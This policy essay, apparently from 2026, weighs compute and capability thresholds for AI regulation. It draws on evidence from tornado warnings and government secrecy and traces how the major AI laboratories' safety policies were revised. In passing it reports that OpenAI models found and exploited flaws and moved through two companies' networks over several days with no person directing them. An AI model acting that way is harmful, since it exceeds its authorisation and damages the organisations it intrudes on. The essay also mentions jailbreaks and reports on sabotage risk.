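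Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to pay people for reporting flaws, improve browsers and install patches faster, without restricting who could own a computer. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the DNA screening that Toner suggests and also tracking dangerous materials. Both would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

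They concede that the early internet had a bad period when teenagers could take down major websites, and that restricting advanced models may help in the short run. This position is close to that of Toner, who wants to use the delay to prepare.

The comparison with older tools is less reassuring after July. An automated flaw-finder gives its user a list of problems, but OpenAI's models found flaws, used them and moved through two companies' networks over several days without a person directing them. The fact that society adapted to the older tools is therefore weak evidence that it can adapt to the new ones as easily.

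Kapoor and Narayanan also say that governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is bad at all three. If they are right, a regulator deciding whether to loosen a threshold should count only the defences that already exist, not those that somebody could build.

Their criteria help distinguish between restrictions. The June suspension was extraordinary on all three because it was an executive action, targeted an expected harm and shut out vetted defenders. The state laws came from legislatures and mostly require companies to produce documentation. The argument for resilience is persuasive against sudden bans but much less so against safeguards that leave a model in use.

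### Which benefits a threshold withholds

Most thresholds add safeguards to a model but still allow it to be sold, so the benefits lost depend on what the safeguards block. People who object to the foregone benefits often argue as if a threshold took away everything a model could do.

| Restriction | What users lose | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and safety frameworks | Little directly | Small developers, who pay for the work |
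| Filters on a hosted model | Some security and biology work | Users without an exemption, especially in an emergency |
| Keeping weights private | Privacy, offline use and the freedom to alter the model | Hospitals, researchers and small firms |
| Suspending all use | Everything for which they lack a substitute | Everyone |

Anthropic lets all users of its general models review code for security problems, patch known flaws, look for flaws in their own software and sort security alerts. Its filters may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic distinguishes this work, which has legitimate uses, from almost always malicious activities such as writing ransomware. Security professionals can apply to a programme with fewer restrictions. Its guidelines include incident response and malware analysis in the tier for defenders, and allow independent researchers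 and open-source maintainers to apply. As written, the guidelines cover the work that Hugging Face needed to do. The programme's value in practice depends on how quickly Anthropic approves people and how many defenders apply before an attack.

A rough formula for the share of a model's benefits that filters withhold is

s × b × (1 − v) × (1 − u),

where s is the share of benefits that comes from sensitive work, b the part of that work the filters block, v the share of blocked users who get an exemption, and u the share of the others who find an adequate substitute. If s is 5% and the other three are one half, the filters withhold about 0.6% of the benefits. Suspending the model would withhold 50%, if half of all users had a substitute. The numbers are invented, but they show how misleading it is to charge the whole value of a model to the safeguards on it.

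The strongest form of the objection is that the blocked work, though a small share of the total, includes research that would save lives, and that no later decision can bring back the people who die in the meantime. Suppose biology filters delay a treatment by three months, and the treatment would save 10,000 people a year. Then 2,500 people die because of the delay. That cost can't be recovered, so the third premise is false if it means that all costs of restriction are recoverable.

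The premise holds only in that the loss from delay is limited and a regulator can compare it with the danger. If the catastrophe she fears would kill 10 million people, the three months of filtering save more lives than they lose if they reduce its probability by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. Filtering may be a reasonable bet for a model that gives real help with pathogens, but it is a very bad one if anyone planning an attack already has a substitute and the filters delay only researchers. If the treatment arrives ten years late, the delay causes 100,000 deaths, and the restriction has to reduce the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point to justify them.

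## Field evidence on whether over-broad rules lose credibility

Restricting AI models means losing some of their benefits, even if everyone obeys the rule. Another objection is that people may stop obeying it. If a threshold catches many harmless models, developers and officials may conclude that crossing it means little. They may then treat the safeguards as paperwork, look for ways around them or campaign to repeal the rule. A rule kept broad for safety would then protect less than a narrower one.

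Over-broad rules could lose credibility through inattention, evasion or outright repeal. An official might skim her two-hundredth safety report of the year, or a developer might stop training just short of the limit. Most of the field evidence comes from outside AI, where people have lived with over-broad warnings and secrecy for decades.

### Tornado warnings

Most tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms; the share in 2008 was 75%, according to a University of Oklahoma research paper by Barnes. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Davies (2011), in *Do we warn too much*, quotes a nurse in Joplin, Missouri, two months after a tornado killed more than 150 people there. The nurse said that residents heard sirens so often that they had become "tone deaf". In its assessment of the disaster, the Weather Service found that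 most of the residents it interviewed had waited for a further sign of danger before taking shelter.

Anecdotes like these can't show whether false alarms lead to more deaths, since some people ignore every warning. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this by comparing parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after adjusting for other influences such as the strength of the tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between places, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

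The same two economists had earlier found that tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Tornadoes with much longer warnings killed more people than tornadoes with none, possibly because people who waited and saw nothing decided the alarm was false.

Later surveys are mixed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. But people's beliefs about how often warnings were false neither matched the actual rate in their county nor predicted what they did. If people don't know that their warnings are unusually unreliable, it is hard to see how the unreliability could put them off. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no effect of the actual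 rate. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter's finding deserves weight because it rests on deaths, which are better evidence than survey answers. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that no adjustment captures. False alarms probably do a moderate amount of harm. Many people still take shelter even though about three in four warnings are false.

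The comparison with AI is loose. Nobody punishes a family for ignoring a siren, whereas a developer above a legal threshold has lawyers to remind it of its duties. Inattention is therefore more likely among the officials who read developers' reports than among the developers themselves.

The other difference is that false alarms are harder to identify with AI models than with tornadoes. A forecaster finds out within the hour whether a tornado came. Suppose that each model above a threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A regulator who covers 200 such models should expect 0.2 catastrophes, so there will probably be none, and all 200 models will look like false alarms even if the threshold is in the right place. Years without a disaster are therefore little evidence that the threshold is wrong. Published test results showing what the covered models can do would give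 people a better basis for judging it.

### Official secrets

Government secrecy is a closer comparison, because the people who handle classified documents are bound by law and know the rules well. In the Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He expected careless and cynical officials to disregard such a system, and self-interested ones to manipulate it.

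A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan similarly argued in its 1997 report on government secrecy that officials would protect important secrets better if there were fewer secrets overall. It linked excessive secrecy to a loss of respect for the system and to leaks. Officials were then classifying roughly 400,000 documents a year as Top Secret, a label meant for information whose disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage.

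This is almost word for word the objection to broad thresholds, and it comes from people with access to the system they were criticising. But the commission relied on testimony and documents. It did not check whether offices that classified more also leaked more, whereas Simmons and Sutter compared places with many and few false alarms. Officials also leak for reasons unrelated to over-classification, such as winning an argument inside the government.

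Later events also count against the prediction of repeal. The volume of classification kept rising for years after the report, and Congress left the system in place. An over-broad rule can evidently survive for decades if a powerful institution finds it convenient. Its survival is little reassurance, though, because a rule may keep its legal force long after people have stopped taking it seriously.

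### How many models the lines catch

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. Only a few of them had passed 10^26. Epoch projects that the number above 10^26 will rise from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030, nearly doubling every year. Current counts are estimates because the large laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

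The Center for Data Innovation argues that this growth blurs the distinction between frontier models and the many other capable systems, which makes special rules for frontier models less targeted. If an agency has enough staff to examine 30 models a year properly and the number rises to 200, each model gets 15% as much attention, and the two or three that deserve a month's work are harder to pick out.

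The number of models above the threshold is a misleading measure of the burden on developers, because 200 models might come from 20 companies, each with one safety framework for all its products. The number of companies above the threshold also depends on who can afford the training. A processor that carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 6.9 million hours to reach 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $140 million.

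Nobody has yet shown that the growing number of models above a threshold has made anyone take it less seriously. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold. The first model crossed that threshold a month later, so the order can't have lost credibility by covering too many models.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed California's law in September 2025, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold for federal rules. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

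David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was already attacking Anthropic's approach that summer. He said mandatory testing would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the rules his company favours often exempt smaller firms.

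In mid-October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks responded the next day in a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on 30 November that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. The article puts the proposed cutoff at about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

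The company-size test in the June framework addresses much of this, because a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run is far below $1 billion a year. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sacks's "eventually" still has some force, because a successful start-up could pass $500 million in revenue without building anything dangerous, and investors would anticipate that.

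On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied with figures that laboratories rarely disclose. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his posts. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer, and that these included models that advanced what AI could do. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A rule based only on a 10^26 threshold would therefore miss some strong models.

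This weakens Sacks's estimate of a hundredfold gap. Some developers may well use 10^27 operations, but at least one leading laboratory has advanced the frontier with less than ten times the proposed threshold. McCandlish also said that people generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, which suggests that outside estimates of how many models exceed 10^26 are too high.

The most dangerous models may still exceed 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning after the initial training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows for exceptions and that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have exceeded 10^26. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That claim is hard to check because the models involved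 were OpenAI's, and McCandlish says Anthropic does not know its competitors' training figures.

McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and would have more models covered by the rules. That makes the proposal more credible than if it bound only Anthropic's rivals. But the added burden on Anthropic is limited, because it already publishes most of what the rules would require.

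### Too broad and too narrow at once

Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about the threshold each criticises. Suppose that 50 models are above 10^25, that 12 of those are above 10^26, and that ten models overall are dangerous enough to need safeguards. Six of the ten are above 10^26, three are between the two thresholds, and one is a distilled model below both.

| Rule | Models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
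|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Above 10^25 | 50 | 41 | 1 |
| Above 10^25, then a short capability test | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Each of the compute thresholds covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Simmons and Sutter found a similar trade-off in tornado warnings. If the Weather Service issued more warnings, it would catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms. The two effects on casualties were about equal, so neither more warnings nor fewer would save lives overall.

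The last row adds information from a hypothetical test that correctly clears 33 of the 41 harmless models and wrongly clears one dangerous model. Half of the models still covered are harmless, the same share as with the 10^26 line, but the rule misses half as many dangerous ones. Better radar similarly lets forecasters miss fewer events without raising the share of warnings that are false alarms.

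Another single measure might not work as well. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

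Any sharp limit also encourages evasion, whether or not it is too broad. After the United States limited chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers to fall just under the limit. Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to reason when it answers, so a developer can stay under them by using less compute for training and letting the model reason for longer.

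### Narrowing a rule without raising the line

Lawmakers can spare harmless models in several ways without changing the threshold. California applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to base the rules mainly on the company instead of on each model, using measures such as annual spending on AI research. A developer couldn't escape such a rule by training more efficiently.

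Size tests address the complaint about small firms, but they also exempt small firms that could do serious harm. For example, a company with 30 employees could distil a strong model and publish the weights, which nobody could then recall. A capability test fits the danger better. Anthropic's framework allows for one later, if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, and recommends that a government agency review the criteria every year. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop and regularly update a capability-based definition.

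A right to rebut, like the EU's, suits models that are clearly behind the frontier. For borderline models, rebuttal may cost as much as compliance, which again favours large firms.

Broad rules are less annoying when the duties are light, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed to gain support, while modest ones close to what companies already do became law. An Illinois bill goes further by requiring outside audits. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, it passed the state's House unanimously despite opposition from technology trade groups. The bill applied only to the very largest developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

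A handful of bills is too few to separate the effect of covering fewer companies from the effect of asking less of them, and industry may have supported the bills simply because the duties were easy. Still, this is the most direct evidence that over-broad AI rules lose political support, and they seem to lose it before they pass. The one sweeping restriction that did take effect, the export controls of June 2026 that cut off Fable and Mythos, lasted less than three weeks. Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules, thinks it permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability.

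### When loosening looks convenient

A rule can also lose credibility when someone loosens it for reasons that look self-serving. Sacks attacked the leaked draft for its low compute threshold, but people who wanted strict regulation attacked it too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, that the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set stronger standards later. He concludes that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

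Cimino said that the preemption language would change and that the risk thresholds, which the draft had copied from California law, probably needed another look. By then the draft had done some damage to Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company, long seen as the safety-minded laboratory, as now on the defensive. Anthropic had already lost some trust earlier in the year when it rewrote its own safety policy.

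Hashim and Mowshowitz are commentators with strong views, and their anger isn't good evidence of what the public or Congress thinks. But the mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the one Stewart feared, in which people conclude that a rule serves whoever administers it. A regulator who raises a threshold because too many harmless models cross it should expect the same suspicion if the companies that benefit asked for the change. Publishing the test results behind the change would help reduce that suspicion.

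### How large the loss of credibility would have to be

The example with ten dangerous models shows roughly how much compliance the broader rule would have to lose for the objection to hold. The 10^25 threshold covers nine of them and the 10^26 threshold covers six. If all ten are equally dangerous, the broader rule protects less only if its breadth pushes compliance below two-thirds of the narrower rule's level. If the three models between the thresholds are half as dangerous as the others, that cutoff rises to 80%.

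That would be a big effect for inattention and evasion, and neither the tornado studies nor the secrecy commission provides good evidence of one that large.

Repeal is more plausible because it removes all of the protection at once. If the narrower rule has a 90% chance of passing and staying in force, the broader one is worse if its chance is below 60%. Given what happened to the more demanding state bills, a gap that large is believable for a rule that puts heavy duties on small firms, but much less so for one that exempts them and requires little more than disclosure.

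The evidence therefore supports the political form of the objection much better than the psychological one. It gives lawmakers good reason to exempt small developers, test capabilities and keep duties light for models that turn out to be harmless, but little reason to raise the compute threshold itself. The disclosure about Claude is a reason not to raise it, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would already fall below the higher threshold.

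## The written record: how AI thresholds have been revised since 2023

Companies and legislatures have been revising AI thresholds for three years. The fourth premise of the asymmetry argument is that waiting brings information. If it does, most revisions should follow from new findings about the danger or society's defences. Anthropic's record is the easiest to check. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy that sets such thresholds, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research centre GovAI. The company has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, with a changelog that gives its reasons.

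### Anthropic's early changes

The first version of Anthropic's policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the trigger to a checkpoint, which requires more tests and faster preparation but no new safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought these abilities needed the stricter protections. That is a respectable reason for loosening the threshold because it concerns the danger itself, but the changelog presents it as a judgement and cites no test results.

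The same version extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin in scale between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its public log of updates that it had missed both earlier requirements. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

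The reasons for relaxing the rules are plausible, though the change looks convenient for a company that had just missed them. The deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and their methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. The second reason is more worrying, because the margin protects people from abilities that the tests miss.

In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the range of people those protections had to stop from stealing model weights. The security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the revision excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological threat it feared would require many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably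 defeats a hosted model's safeguards, than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

This argument is weaker than it looks because one thief can publish the weights and give many people an unguarded model. LLaMA's weights became public after someone posted a single link.

Anthropic also added a threshold in October 2024 for models that significantly advance AI research, and another in March 2025 for models that substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

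### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build them in time. Version 3.0 dropped that language and now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Protecting model weights from theft by states changed from a commitment to a recommendation. The policy also no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this change.

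Anthropic kept its existing protections and added two duties. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering important internal models as well as public ones. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

Its main stated reason was competition. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force a pause. The people assessing a model were therefore under pressure to conclude that it was below the threshold. He didn't think they had made unreasonable judgments, but he expected the pressure to grow.

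Suppose a company would lose 100 units of value, through damaged trust, if it wrongly denied that its model had crossed a threshold. If declaring a crossing forces a pause that loses it 80 units, a company that considers only its own interests will declare when it puts the chance of a crossing above 80%. If declaring loses it 10 units, it will declare at anything above 10%. Milder consequences therefore lead to earlier warnings, but each warning also protects people less. Having an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would reduce the pressure to deny a crossing without weakening the consequences.

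Karnofsky also thought that the security required at the next thresholds was unachievable in the time available and therefore useless as a target. He thought the ASL-3 protections had worked better because they were ambitious but achievable, and he credited the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak.

He also points out that Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The regulator in the earlier worked example learned the truth within a year, but Anthropic's experience suggests that learning it may take longer. Waiting caused little disruption here, though, because customers could use the model throughout and the filters affected only a narrow range of requests.

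Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but later became more positive. They think it's better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't honour, and they already doubted that it would ever pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed people in a way that a report admitting high risk will not. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

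Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but as Williams and Freund note, it did little to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

### The threshold for automated research

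In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI that automates AI research into two levels. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, it reached the lower level, and Anthropic had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that it was becoming harder to rule that level out with confidence. Two weeks later the rewrite replaced both levels with a single threshold, which a model meets if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic did not simply escape the reporting duty, since it had already started writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground, but it did remove the lower level just as its models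 were approaching it.

In April, Anthropic clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI, not researchers' productivity, which can double without doubling progress. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by nine, a year of doubled progress has to multiply it by 81.

The July version narrowed the threshold further by excluding cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI's help, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to what would otherwise have happened, but nobody would observe an acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count this because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. The reasoning is sensible, but the old wording might have covered this case.

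A week later, on 15 July, the models in the company's next Risk Report were assessed. That report, published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. No measurement of research speed is accurate to within 1.5%, so whether they had crossed it was largely a matter of judgement.

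Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in an amendment to its stock-market listing documents, that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, and Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

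A threshold that counts expectations is an improvement for anyone worried about irreversible steps, because the research behind an acceleration is over by the time benchmarks show it. Anthropic admitted in the same documents that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

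The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Under the new policy, the declaration commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and reports with outside review, but not to a pause. But the evidence may simply have become too strong to deny, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

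### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also cut its levels to two, High and Critical, and removed persuasion from the framework, planning to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead.

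In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers. Two leading companies had now reached opposite conclusions, within five months of each other, about whether persuasion and this kind of ability needed a threshold.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track are close to the asymmetry argument. A harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly and can be corrected by society doesn't qualify, however large it is.

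OpenAI's April 2025 framework also kept a commitment to stop. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends. When Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for its release. A halt on these terms may still be useful, but it is closer to Anthropic's present policy than the wording of the two policies suggests.

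By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, a rare public figure for a safeguard's overhead. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would apply a safeguard long before release.

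### How a rival's release can loosen a company's rules

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. According to The Decoder, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't increase. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer, and the company's adoption of the protocols depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

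Suppose company A releases a model that can help novices with pathogens, and gives it weak filters. Company B invokes its clause and weakens its own filters until they are only slightly better than A's. Company C sees two such models on the market and does the same. A's decision has loosened the rules at three companies, although none of them has moved a threshold. If A later repairs its filters, B and C still have to choose to restore theirs.

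The clause makes more sense if A has published the weights, because attackers then have the model permanently. If A only hosts the model, it could fix the filters within a week, and B would have weakened its safeguards to match a temporary mistake. The clause also assumes that the people B's filters were stopping can use A's model. Kimi K3's hardware requirements show that this may be true of a state agency but not of an amateur.

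Williams and Freund show that Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it loosen its restrictions. Under the first version, the company could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. Under the second, it could do so if another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds soon without equivalent safeguards.

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. For its most capable models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to do more, including delaying development if necessary, if it has either clear evidence that it's well ahead or strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a comparable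 cost, but doesn't promise to delay development for it.

The default matters because companies know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The less a company knows, the more often its obligations depend on the default. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic can establish what its rivals are doing 30% of the time, and that they turn out to be careful in half of those cases. Under the old default, it keeps strong safeguards unless it has proof that rivals are lax, so it keeps them 85% of the time. Under the new one, leaving aside cases where it is far ahead, it is required to have them only when it has proof that rivals are careful, which is 15% of the time.

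### Fixed baselines in practice

OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline for biology and a fixed 2024 baseline to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. A model reaches the High level for research if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. If AI tools raised output by 40% a year, a comparison with the previous year would always show a 40% gain, while a comparison with 2024 would show that output had nearly quadrupled after four years.

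Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons guards against the same gradual drift. Without it, a model able to replace a scarce weapons expert might not count if an earlier model could already do so. But Anthropic has dropped the dated baseline from its research threshold. Instead of comparing progress with 2018–2024, the threshold now compares it with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has observed without such help. Anthropic has to estimate the expected progress, which becomes harder every year that AI does more of the research.

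Both companies use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they allow comparisons with current rivals when deciding how to respond. Their responses can therefore still drift as their rivals change, despite the fixed baselines. Anthropic has some protection against this because it must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

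Fixed baselines also become harder to test against over time. A study of whether a model helps novices more than the tools of 2021 would need a control group with only those tools, but anyone recruited today uses the current internet.

### Who can change the legal thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The Act therefore allows corrections in both directions without changing the threshold.

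The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because they make a given amount of computing more dangerous, but more efficient hardware can justify raising it because more ordinary models then exceed it. The Commission doesn't have to find that society has become better at coping before changing the threshold.

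Political pressure to relax these rules began before the Act was adopted. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying most AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies. The Act kept binding rules, and the threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026.

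California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, including the 10^26 threshold, and to recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, so the threshold is harder to revise than the EU's, but the department has to look at the evidence each year even if no company is lobbying for a change.

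New York loosened its AI law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. The changes, enacted in March 2026, brought the law closer to California's and removed distilled models from its scope. The stated reason was consistency between the states, not a finding that distilled models are safe.

### How many revisions loosened the rules

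The table lists sixteen changes since 2023. The February 2026 rewrite counts as two, one for what Anthropic gave up and one for the reports it added.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason given | Evidence published with it | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic makes autonomous replication a checkpoint | Looser | Danger lower than assumed | Reasoning only | No |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months, not three | Looser | Rushed tests were worse | Account of its own lapses | No |
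| Oct 2024 | Anthropic adds an AI research threshold | Tighter | Progress could outrun testing | Reasoning only | Reworded four times |
| Jan 2025 | US revokes the order containing the 10^26 threshold | Looser | Barrier to innovation | Reasoning only | No |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes | Tighter | Clearer rules beyond ASL-3 | Reasoning only | Replaced in 2026 |
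| Apr 2025 | OpenAI adds its rival clause | Looser | Rivals may lack safeguards | Reasoning only | Framework being rewritten |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework | Looser | Other policies cover it | Reasoning only | Framework being rewritten |
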